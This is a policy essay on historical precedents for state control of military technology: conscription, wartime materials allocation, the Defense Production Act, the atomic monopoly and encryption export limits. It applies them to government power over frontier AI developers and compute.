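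It's also unclear how much compulsion mattered. Scheve and Stasavage measure mass mobilisation, which can include volunteers. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, was already asking the wealthy to pay more in 1914, arguing that millions of others were volunteering to risk their lives. Conscription probably strengthened the argument, as it did in Canada, but the number of people serving may have been enough to prompt it.

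### Votes

Conscription also helped men to win the vote, but mainly during wars. Between 1817 and the early 2000s, countries that still excluded some men extended the vote to new classes 47 times in 1,371 country-years. The estimated chance of such an extension in any year was about 1.5 per cent without conscription, 2.3 per cent with conscription in peacetime, and 11.9 per cent with conscription in wartime. These estimates adjust for income, urbanisation and several other factors, but they are far from precise because there were so few extensions.

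The pattern suggests that governments were compensating men who faced real danger. If rulers had feared a revolt by armed conscripts, we would expect other democratic reforms too, especially just after wars, when soldiers came home. But conscription did not make countries more likely to become democracies or to pass reforms that gave the vote only to women. Britain did give some women the vote in 1918, in the same law that removed the property qualification for men. It did so partly because of women's war work, so civilians could also bargain.

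Conscript armies did not reliably protect existing democracies. Argentina had conscription when its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In 1961, French conscripts in Algeria helped defeat a generals' revolt against President Charles de Gaulle by refusing to follow rebel officers. Across many countries, however, conscription had no measurable effect on the risk of a coup.

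### If machines do the fighting

Rulers have always needed people to fight for them, and those people could refuse. A 2026 essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, links this dependence to the history of democracy. When heavily armoured horsemen won battles, a small elite could hold power. Guns gave the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men, so governments needed their support. The essay predicts that the next advantage will come from better information and mass-produced smart weapons, so a government could arm itself even if most people opposed it. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and cheap surveillance would help the government find dissenters.

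The history only partly fits this argument. One reader of the essay pointed out that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, long before most countries became democratic. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but remained an autocracy. Needing ordinary soldiers may give a ruler a reason to make concessions, but many rulers have relied on punishment instead.

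In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects machines to make wars more frequent and less decisive, because fewer people will die fighting. War settles disputes partly by showing how much each side will endure, and a battle between machines reveals little about that. An attacker who wants to inflict serious harm may therefore be more tempted to target civilians. Gartzke is writing about conflict between states, but his argument also applies to domestic politics, because if fewer families lose someone, fewer voters have a personal reason to oppose a war.

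Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews explanations of why democracies arose and lasted, and asks how advanced AI might change the conditions that supported them. He concludes that the main threats to democracy are the automation of civilian work and rising inequality, with the automation of armies and cheaper repression as lesser contributors. A government that can raise money from automated industry would depend less on workers' taxes and have less to fear from strikes.

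No country has replaced its army with machines, so the closest evidence comes from democracies that stopped drafting people. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies. This is good evidence that a democracy can survive without a draft once people have the vote. It is weaker evidence about armies of machines, because volunteer soldiers are still people who can refuse an unlawful order.

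The end of the draft may still have made long wars easier to fight. The United States fought in Afghanistan for almost twenty years with volunteers, whereas the draft had spread opposition to the Vietnam War to millions of households. Top tax rates have fallen since the world wars, but the top US income tax rate fell from 91 per cent in 1963 to 70 per cent in 1965, while the draft was still in force. This fits Scheve and Stasavage's view that the argument for taxing the rich depended on the sacrifices of mass war, and that a peacetime draft could not sustain it.

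People without weapons can also put pressure on a government. Voters can remove it, legislatures can refuse it money, courts can overrule it and workers can strike. But elections and court rulings work only if officials and armed forces obey them. A ruler who controlled a dependable automated force would have less reason to comply, so replacing human soldiers would be more serious than ending conscription.

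Whether machines can replace soldiers to that extent is doubtful. Critics of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argue that a government needs troops, police and some public consent to hold territory. They say robots could not protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel most of it. Defenders of the essay reply that a government that wanted only minerals and had robots to extract them might not need consent. Both sides accept that much depends on how much violence a ruler will use.

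Ukraine, which has built drones on an enormous scale, lowered its minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it still needed soldiers. Drones can make crossing open ground deadly, but people still hold trenches, repair equipment and fly most of the drones. For now, even an army with many unmanned weapons has to draw heavily on the population.

### Are scarce experts the new conscripts?

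An automated army would still depend on the people who design and maintain it. If those people are hard to replace, they could have some of the bargaining power that conscripts once had.

Governments learned in the world wars that scientists could be more useful in laboratories than in combat. The British physicist Henry Moseley volunteered in 1914 and was killed at Gallipoli the next year. In the Second World War, Britain exempted people in listed "reserved occupations" from call-up, and American draft boards deferred men whose civilian work was essential. The US Army also moved draftees with technical training out of ordinary units and sent some to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

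Draft deferments gave the American government power over experts who never served in the military. In 1965 the Selective Service System, the agency that ran the draft, described how it used deferments to steer young men into useful careers, a practice it called "channeling". An engineer who left an approved job risked losing his deferment. The government also drafted doctors for their medical skills under a 1950 law, which set a precedent for conscripting a profession.

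The United States can no longer use the threat of conscription in ordinary times, so it has to persuade AI experts to help. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the army on technology while keeping their civilian careers.

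Detachment 201 has little in common with a draft. The executives chose to join and entered at a senior rank, and their commissions gave the army no authority over their companies' models. The detachment is better evidence that the government needs outside expertise than that it can compel people to provide it. It may even increase the companies' influence over the army, since officers with interests in the industry are advising a potential customer.

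AI staff can put strong pressure on their employers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But in 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons.

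Experts can also emigrate, though governments may try to stop them. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government accused him of communist sympathies in 1950 and kept him in the country for five years before letting him go to China, where he led missile development. An AI researcher who leaves today can take a lot of knowledge, but will need another employer with enough compute to use it. Export controls may also make it illegal to share some of that knowledge abroad.

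Experts' bargaining power is unlikely to benefit the public as much as conscripts' did. A government could not pay millions of soldiers what their service was worth, so it offered benefits such as votes and pensions, which reached whole classes of people. But it can win over a few thousand engineers with salaries, shares or interesting work. OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a chief executive, and many of them had a financial stake in the company. Some experts will resign on principle, but nobody elected them to decide which uses of AI the public should accept.

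### Which powers need a mass army

Preparing for war can centralise a state without conscription. A government needs money, legal authority and competent officials to tax, borrow, keep secrets, license exports and direct its suppliers, but it does not need to draft anyone. It could therefore control who has access to a frontier AI model, and perhaps how a company develops one, with a workforce smaller than an infantry division. The export-control directive of June 2026 took two leading models offline without requiring anything of most Americans.

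The large wartime taxes on the rich, by contrast, appear to have needed mass service. Much of the extension of the vote to men during wars also appears to have needed it, and resulted from the combination of conscription and danger. The administrative effects of the draft fall in between. Conscription gave governments an urgent reason to register and examine their populations, but they could have built many of the same records for other purposes.

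Without conscription, the public loses a chance to demand something in exchange for new government powers. Conscripts know what the government is taking from them, but few people will notice a classified test of an AI model, let alone organise against it. AI companies do notice, and they have the money and lawyers to resist. They may win limits that also protect the public, such as a ban on mass surveillance, but they can just as easily settle for a better contract.

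The absence of a mass army also affects how long the new powers might last. Millions of veterans and their families defended military pensions after the wars that created them. Government powers over AI would have far fewer supporters, mainly the agencies that use them and the companies that gain from them. This could make the powers easier to repeal, but only if legislators know enough about them to want to. When a legislature grants such a power, it could require regular reports and set an expiry date, which would give the public some of the leverage it once had through military service.

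## Does it depend on industrial mobilisation?

In 1942 the American armed forces had more money than American factories could turn into weapons. The government therefore decided who could have steel, copper and aluminium, and paid for most of the new factories. Frontier AI has so far grown without either measure, but the government kept some of its wartime powers in the Defense Production Act and could use them if chips or electricity ran short.

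### The War Production Board

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct American industry. In February it stopped civilian car production, and the car makers turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Military spending rose from about 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to about 40 per cent in 1944.

At first the board relied on priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier filled first but did not limit how much anyone could order. If a steel mill can make 100 tons and has top-rated orders for 150, it can't use the ratings to decide which 50 tons to refuse. The army and navy gave top ratings to so many orders that officials had to create higher ones. In July 1942 shipbuilders had to cut back because they lacked steel plate, valves and engines. Economists at the board calculated that the military's plans for 1943 exceeded the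 economy's capacity, and the services reduced them after a bitter argument.

The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this scramble with a system for allocating the available metal. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) reported that the plan began partial operation on 1 April 1943 and full operation on 1 July, with fourteen "claimant agencies". They included the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the office that sent supplies to allies and the Office of Civilian Supply.

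Every quarter, these agencies told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed. The board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, which passed shares on to their suppliers. For example, the army might give some of its steel to a tank maker, which would give part of that to the firm making its turrets.

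The board's own account, *Controlled Materials Plan*, describes how it centrally divided metal among the agencies and kept records to stop any of them from overdrawing. The board made a few very large decisions and left thousands of smaller ones about detailed distribution to the agencies and companies. It could cut off materials to a company that broke the rules, and a deliberate violation was a crime. Because almost every weapon contained at least one of the three metals, controlling them let the board influence most of industry.

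The plan probably did more to balance production than to increase it, though many textbooks credit it with ending the bottlenecks. American munitions output peaked in November 1943, four months after the plan came fully into operation, so most of the growth had happened without it.

The government revived a narrower form of the plan during the Korean War. Time reported that from 1 July 1951 the government would control the three metals only in defence production, leaving civilian manufacturers to compete for the rest.

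### Public factories under private management

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States spent about $26 billion on new manufacturing plant, and the government paid for about two-thirds of it. Companies were reluctant to build factories that might have no customers after the war, so the government's Defense Plant Corporation paid for many plants, kept ownership of them and leased them to private firms, often with an option to buy. The government came to own more than 90 per cent of the country's synthetic rubber capacity and over half of its aluminium capacity. It also subsidised private investment by letting companies write off approved plants against tax over five years, much faster than usual.

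Private managers ran these factories day to day, but the government owned them and so had power over what happened to them later. Before the war, Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium. Afterwards the government transferred plants that Alcoa had been running to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, which ended the monopoly.

### What the Defense Production Act kept

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 with seven titles, or groups of powers. It let four expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four covered wages and prices, labour disputes, consumer and property credit, and the requisition of property. The remaining three give the president much less power than the wartime government had.

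| Part of the Act | What the government can do | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put defence orders first and allocate materials | Vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Title III | Pay for more supply through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Coal plants and gas pipelines in 2026 |
| Title VII | Collect information and arrange voluntary agreements among companies | Munitions makers in 2026 |

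Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the main power to compel, which the president can use when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also describes a scarcity test. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The report presents this test as a condition for using Title I in general, but the Defense Production Act applies it to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so a single priority order may not need to pass it.

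Title III of the Defense Production Act works by paying companies. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, most of it for the pandemic, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $30.4 billion more. Some of the recent spending is only loosely connected with the armed forces. In 2026 the Energy Department offered up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Several projects were in places where Republican candidates faced close races, and officials promised lower energy bills as well as greater security. An official finding that something is essential to defence is therefore weak evidence that defence was the reason for funding it.

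Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate under voluntary agreements, with some protection from competition law. President Trump invoked this provision for weapons makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could in principle use such an agreement to coordinate their defences against theft.

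The government has already applied the Act's information powers to AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials would have learned from the reports what companies were developing, but would not have gained the power to veto it. The revocation left the DPA unchanged, so another president could try again to require such reports.

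### A temporary law that Congress keeps renewing

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. The Act has lapsed twice in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Three short extensions followed the second lapse. The latest, in a funding law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Government funding runs out on the same day.

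Some powers would survive a lapse. The provisions on voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investment are permanent. During the first lapse, which spanned the Gulf War, the government relied on other laws, including a section of the 1948 draft law. That section, which is still in force, lets the president place compulsory orders for military supplies and take over a plant whose owner refuses. Nobody has tested whether it covers an AI model or time on a data centre's chips.

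Expiry dates do at least give Congress regular chances to set limits. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the DPA to 2031 and allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This restriction would be modest, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force. The bill would also loosen the rules on finance by raising the limit on uncommitted money in the DPA's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and removing the need for an act of Congress before some of the larger payments.

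### A priority order for computing power

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and also rents out computing power. The Pentagon gives it a priority order for the use of 30,000 accelerators for 90 days. The order takes 64.8 million of the 216 million accelerator-hours the developer would normally have in that time, or 30 per cent.

Before the order, the developer was using 50,000 accelerators to serve customers, 40,000 for a 90-day training run and 10,000 for research. The law would let it choose which of these to cut, as long as it met the order and any other defence orders with an equal or higher rating. The table is based on the assumption that the work takes proportionally longer on fewer chips.

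| Where the 30,000 come from | Left for customers | Left for training | Delay to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from training | 50,000 | 10,000 | 67.5 days |
| All from customers | 20,000 | 40,000 | None |
| 30 per cent from each use | 35,000 | 28,000 | 27 days |

A priority order can therefore delay a new model by more than two months, even if nobody in government intends to control development. If the developer protects its training run instead, it must cut customers' capacity by 60 per cent.

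The Pentagon would pay $194.4 million for the computing it uses, at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. Federal rules forbid suppliers to charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one. If the developer could have earned $5 per chip-hour by using the chips for its own products, it would lose $2 per chip-hour, or $129.6 million in all, and that loss would not appear in any budget.

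Customers who have to wait may get no compensation, because the DPA protects a supplier from claims for damages caused by obeying an order. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines while military orders took precedence. A jury awarded the airline about $25 million, but in 1976 an appeals court set the award aside and held that the protection could apply even when officials had asked informally for priority.

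Customers with priority ratings do better in a shortage. GAO, the US government's auditor, found that shortages of steel, aluminium and electronic components in 1973 and early 1974 hurt defence contractors less than other firms, because the contractors had ratings.

The order in this example settles who gets the chips, but not which model will run on them, whether the developer's staff must help, or whether the developer's limits on military use still apply. An order to a cloud company would raise fewer questions, since it normally sells time on chips. A developer that sells only access to its models could argue that it doesn't sell what the Pentagon is ordering.

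### Can the Act change the terms or the model?

The legal dispute became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. The government might want an existing model without the company's usage restrictions, or it might want the company to train a different model.

The government can rely on the breadth of Title I to remove the restrictions. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract, and that power would mean little if the company could write conditions that defeated the contract's purpose. On this view, a rule about what the army may do with a model differs from a rule about delivery or payment. Courts also often defer to presidents on national security.

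The company can reply that Title I concerns the order in which it serves customers. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and a usage policy that applies to everyone looks like such a term. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or compel it to make something it considered unsafe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the government might try to overrule a company's objections, and the dispute could then go to court.

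A demand for retraining is harder to defend. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and a model retrained to drop its usual refusals may count as a new product. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump ordered officials to use the DPA to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with another company and accepted a contract, so no court had to decide whether the order was lawful.

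There is also a technical difficulty, which the former AI-lab engineer jhallard describes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The government can't specify the result of a training run as exactly as the thickness of a steel plate, which it can measure on delivery, because developers themselves don't fully understand how the training that shapes a model's behaviour affects its capabilities. Some lawyers also think compelled retraining could violate the company's freedom of speech. The government could answer that it's buying a tool and isn't asking the company to express an opinion.

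The two demands are connected in practice, because a Pentagon that won the argument over terms might still receive a model trained to refuse some requests. jhallard expects that even a successful order for an existing model would lose much of its value within a few months, as competitors released better ones. He also offers a thought experiment in which forced retraining slows work and causes senior researchers to leave. Though hypothetical, it identifies a limit that wartime planners did not face to the same degree, since the government could move steel from one factory to another without losing the knowledge needed to make more.

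The government's case seems strongest for computing power that a company already sells and weakest for a new version of a model. The DPA therefore mainly gives officials power over use and access. Using it can disrupt development, as the 67.5-day delay shows, but officials can do little to direct development with it.

### Who pays for the machines

The four largest spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Much of this spending now goes to data centres. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

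The Senate's main defence spending bill for fiscal 2027 would provide $1,072.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The four companies' plans equal about two-thirds of that amount and half of the administration's full defence request, which is about $1.45 trillion according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

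Most of the defence budget goes on people, operations and weapons, so these totals show little about who finances AI. However, the request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own. The table compares this sum and the companies' plans with factory financing in the Second World War.

| What the money was for | Public | Private | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US manufacturing plant, 1940–45 | About $17 billion | About $9 billion | About two-thirds |
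| Government AI infrastructure (2027 request) and the four companies' capital spending (2026 plans) | $46 billion | About $725 billion | About 6% |

The bottom row is a rough comparison, because the companies also build warehouses and offices, and some of their data centres are abroad. But if only half of their spending were for AI, the public share would still be about 11 per cent. Congress may never approve the $46 billion. It is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes, and Democrats are about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

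Unlike the manufacturers of 1940, AI companies expect to keep their commercial customers, so the government doesn't have to take on the risk of idle plants, but it also doesn't gain an owner's rights.

### When money is not the shortage

Private finance now pays for much of what public finance paid for in the 1940s, but it can't replace the allocation of scarce materials. The Controlled Materials Plan dealt with a shortage that more money could not quickly relieve. Heavy private spending can make such a shortage more likely, because more buyers compete for the same chips and transformers.

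The Pentagon can pay for what it ordinarily needs. The $194.4 million order in the example is about 0.02 per cent of the Senate's defence bill, and a slightly higher offer might persuade a cloud company to find the chips voluntarily. Compulsion becomes more attractive if companies have already promised their capacity to other customers for years ahead, if the armed forces need a large amount within days, or if a supplier refuses to sell at any price.

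A compute shortage would be easier to manage than a steel shortage in one respect, because a data centre can switch to another user's work, while officials can't recover the steel from a finished ship. jhallard estimates that redirecting existing capacity could take weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. An American version of the wartime plan could give each agency a quarterly allotment of accelerator-hours and would need to deal with only a few large cloud companies.

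Increasing the supply of chips would be much harder. The United States produced most of its own steel in 1943, but factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A priority order could make an American chip designer redirect its deliveries, but it could not compel a Taiwanese factory to make more. AI would most resemble the economy of 1942 if a war closed that factory, because the government could then only ration the chips it had while it waited years for new plants.

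The United States has more control over its electricity supply. Congress has designated energy as a strategic and critical material under Title I of the DPA, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2025). The Clinton and Bush administrations used the act to keep electricity and gas flowing to Californian utilities during the state's energy crisis in 2000 and 2001. In 2026 the president found that transformers and transmission lines, which data centres also need, were essential to defence. This allowed the Energy Department to spend DPA money on them.

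So far the government has responded to the demand for electricity mostly with subsidies and ordinary regulation. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate proposal to speed up permits for power lines and make data centres pay for the transmission they need. If such measures work, officials may never have to ration electricity between uses such as military models and hospital software.

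Private funding could also run out before chips or electricity do. AI companies have signed long-term contracts for computing power, assuming that revenue and investment will keep growing. In jhallard's scenario, a confrontation with the government frightens investors, and the government then guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and closer oversight. An ordinary market downturn could have the same result. Officials who considered the company essential to defence would have a reason to rescue it, and as its lender they could demand a say in development that the DPA does not clearly give them.

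## How have states controlled military technologies in peacetime?

After 1945 the United States kept almost complete control of atomic energy, even though it sent most of its soldiers home and closed down its war economy. It also tried to control encryption, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them, but it had largely given up by 2000. Comparing the two cases shows what a government needs in order to control a technology in peacetime, and how much of that it has for frontier AI.

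### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, and most of the work was industrial. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and separating it from the almost identical uranium-238 required enormous factories. The project cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates on his blog, Restricted Data, that 63 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

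About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak in 1944. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge did not exist before the war and had about 75,000 residents by 1945. Private companies built and ran the plants, and DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project also relied on the war economy. It had top priority ratings from the War Production Board, and when copper ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury for the magnet windings at Oak Ridge.

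Most Manhattan Project workers knew only what their own jobs required, and many learned what they had been making when newspapers reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence knew much more, including bomb designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on from Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how the philosopher Toby Ord applies this history to AI. Ord expects key ideas to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind.

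*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American output. That is about right for its most expensive year, but the total cost was roughly 0.8 per cent of one year's output. The four biggest technology companies plan capital spending for 2026 equal to more than 2 per cent of American output. In the 1940s only a government would pay for such a project, but now private companies would too.

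### A monopoly created in peacetime

In August 1946, the US Congress gave the government more legal power over atomic energy than it had over any other industry, even though the country was demobilising. The armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and Congress let the draft lapse for over a year. The atomic project lost more than 10,000 people as the war ended and kept shrinking until late 1946, according to Restricted Data.

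The army supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given officers a large role in atomic policy. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. Congress later passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which instead set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. A committee of officers could object to the commission's decisions, and if the secretary of war or the navy agreed with an objection, the president made the final decision.

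The Act dealt separately with material, factories and knowledge. All fissile material, meaning enriched uranium and plutonium, became the commission's property, with compensation for any previous owner. Miners could still own uranium ore in the ground, but once it was extracted, nobody could transfer more than trivial amounts without a licence. Only the commission could own plants capable of making enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private contractors could run these plants under government inspection, and laboratories could keep small research facilities.

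The Act's most unusual rules governed knowledge. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. People later called such information "born secret" because it was restricted from the moment somebody thought of it, even somebody who had never worked for the government. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and required inventors to report such inventions to the commission within 60 days.

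One statute controlled development, access and use. This shows that a government can hold such powers without a mass army. It is weaker evidence that a government can take control from private owners, because the army already had the factories and the bombs, and there was no civilian atomic industry to resist. A similar law for frontier AI would take the main business of several large companies, whose owners could demand enormous compensation.

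The Act also came before the Cold War had fully begun. The Nuclear Museum describes a lull in weapons work that lasted until the Truman Doctrine of March 1947, which committed the United States to containing communism, and the Berlin blockade of 1948. In Higgs's terms, the government gained authority over atomic energy while spending less on it. The government therefore already had its legal monopoly when the rivalry with the Soviet Union became more serious.

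Control over private knowledge proved hard to enforce. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews. Six months later the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

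### Why Congress let companies in

The 1946 Act allowed for commercial atomic power, but companies could not own a large reactor or its fuel. Congress lifted much of this restriction in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

By then the monopoly was protecting less. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* concludes that extreme secrecy had become obsolete. Britain had helped build the wartime bomb, but the 1946 Act cut it off from American information. It still tested its own bomb in 1952 and was already building a nuclear power station. Secrecy was now keeping American companies from learning things that foreign engineers knew or would soon work out.

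There were also political and commercial reasons. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful atomic technology with other countries, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence. He needed Congress to permit this. Electricity companies and equipment makers wanted to enter the business, and many Republicans did not want the government to control a new source of power.

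Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, companies could patent civilian inventions, own reactors if they had a licence, and see some restricted data if their staff passed security checks. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons and its ownership of the fuel, which it leased to companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. It could also inspect reactors and withdraw licences. The government gave up owning the civilian industry but could still decide who took part and on what terms.

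Companies remained cautious even with this freedom, because a serious accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised public money for damage above what private insurers would cover. The government could therefore relax its control gradually while the civilian industry depended on it for fuel, information and insurance.

### Secret patents

A milder form of control over knowledge applies to inventions in general. During both world wars, Congress let officials order that patent applications be kept secret. Officials lifted 6,575 of these orders after 1945, but nearly 2,400 were in force by 1951, according to the encyclopedia entry *Invention Secrecy Act*. The Invention Secrecy Act made the power permanent that year.

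The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention until it lifts the order. Orders last a year, but officials can keep renewing them, and inventors can claim compensation.

At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The US patent office had issued 356 that year, up from 125 the year before. The navy and air force requested 281 of the 2024 orders, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, requested only two. Most orders cover government-funded work, according to the federation's *Invention Secrecy 2016*. Orders on private inventors without government funding numbered 49 in 2016, 25 in 2023 and none in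 2024.

The Act covers only people who apply for a patent. An inventor who publishes an idea immediately, or keeps it as a trade secret, never gives officials the chance to issue an order. Frontier developers protect most of their training methods as trade secrets, so the Act gives the government little control over them.

### The NSA and the professors

The NSA had little competition in cryptography before the 1970s. Then banks and other businesses began sending valuable information between computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if somebody was listening.

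An example with small numbers shows how two people can agree on a secret key while someone listens. They openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly chooses 6, calculates 5<sup>6</sup>, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly chooses 15 and sends 19, calculated the same way. The first person then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key. The listener has seen only 5, 23, 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer work out the secret choices in a practical time.

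The NSA considered public-key cryptography classified, but Diffie and Hellman had found it without access to classified material, and cryptography had no "born secret" rule that classified ideas from the moment of their creation. The idea was also short, which made it very hard to withdraw after publication.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) by letter that its publications and a planned conference might break the law on exporting weapons technology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) attributes the warning to the agency, but *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) reports that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied this and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The conference went ahead, with professors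 presenting some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend any court case, and the government took no action.

In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to obtain an order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. It also considered an order on a voice scrambler by a private inventor, Carl Nicolai. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), two of the agency's directorates thought this order unnecessary, and one official pointed out that the scrambler used techniques already in the public domain. Another directorate wanted the order anyway, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". The government lifted both orders within months, after the inventors protested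 publicly.

Inman then tried persuasion. The NSA began discussing its concerns with universities in 1979, and researchers agreed to a voluntary system in which they could send papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida served on the group that designed the system but dissented. Vermeer considers this consensus a success and partly blames its collapse for the later failure of the controls. But cooperation was easy when few people had money at stake, so the growth of the commercial market may explain both why the consensus collapsed and why the controls failed.

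### Export limits and the Clipper chip

The US government had more power over exports than over research. It classed encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could usually get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a computer that tests a billion keys a second would take to try every possible key.

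| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | About 10<sup>22</sup> years |

Encryption limited to a fixed key length became easier to break as computers improved. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit message in eight days using borrowed workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Compute thresholds for AI models also become outdated, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

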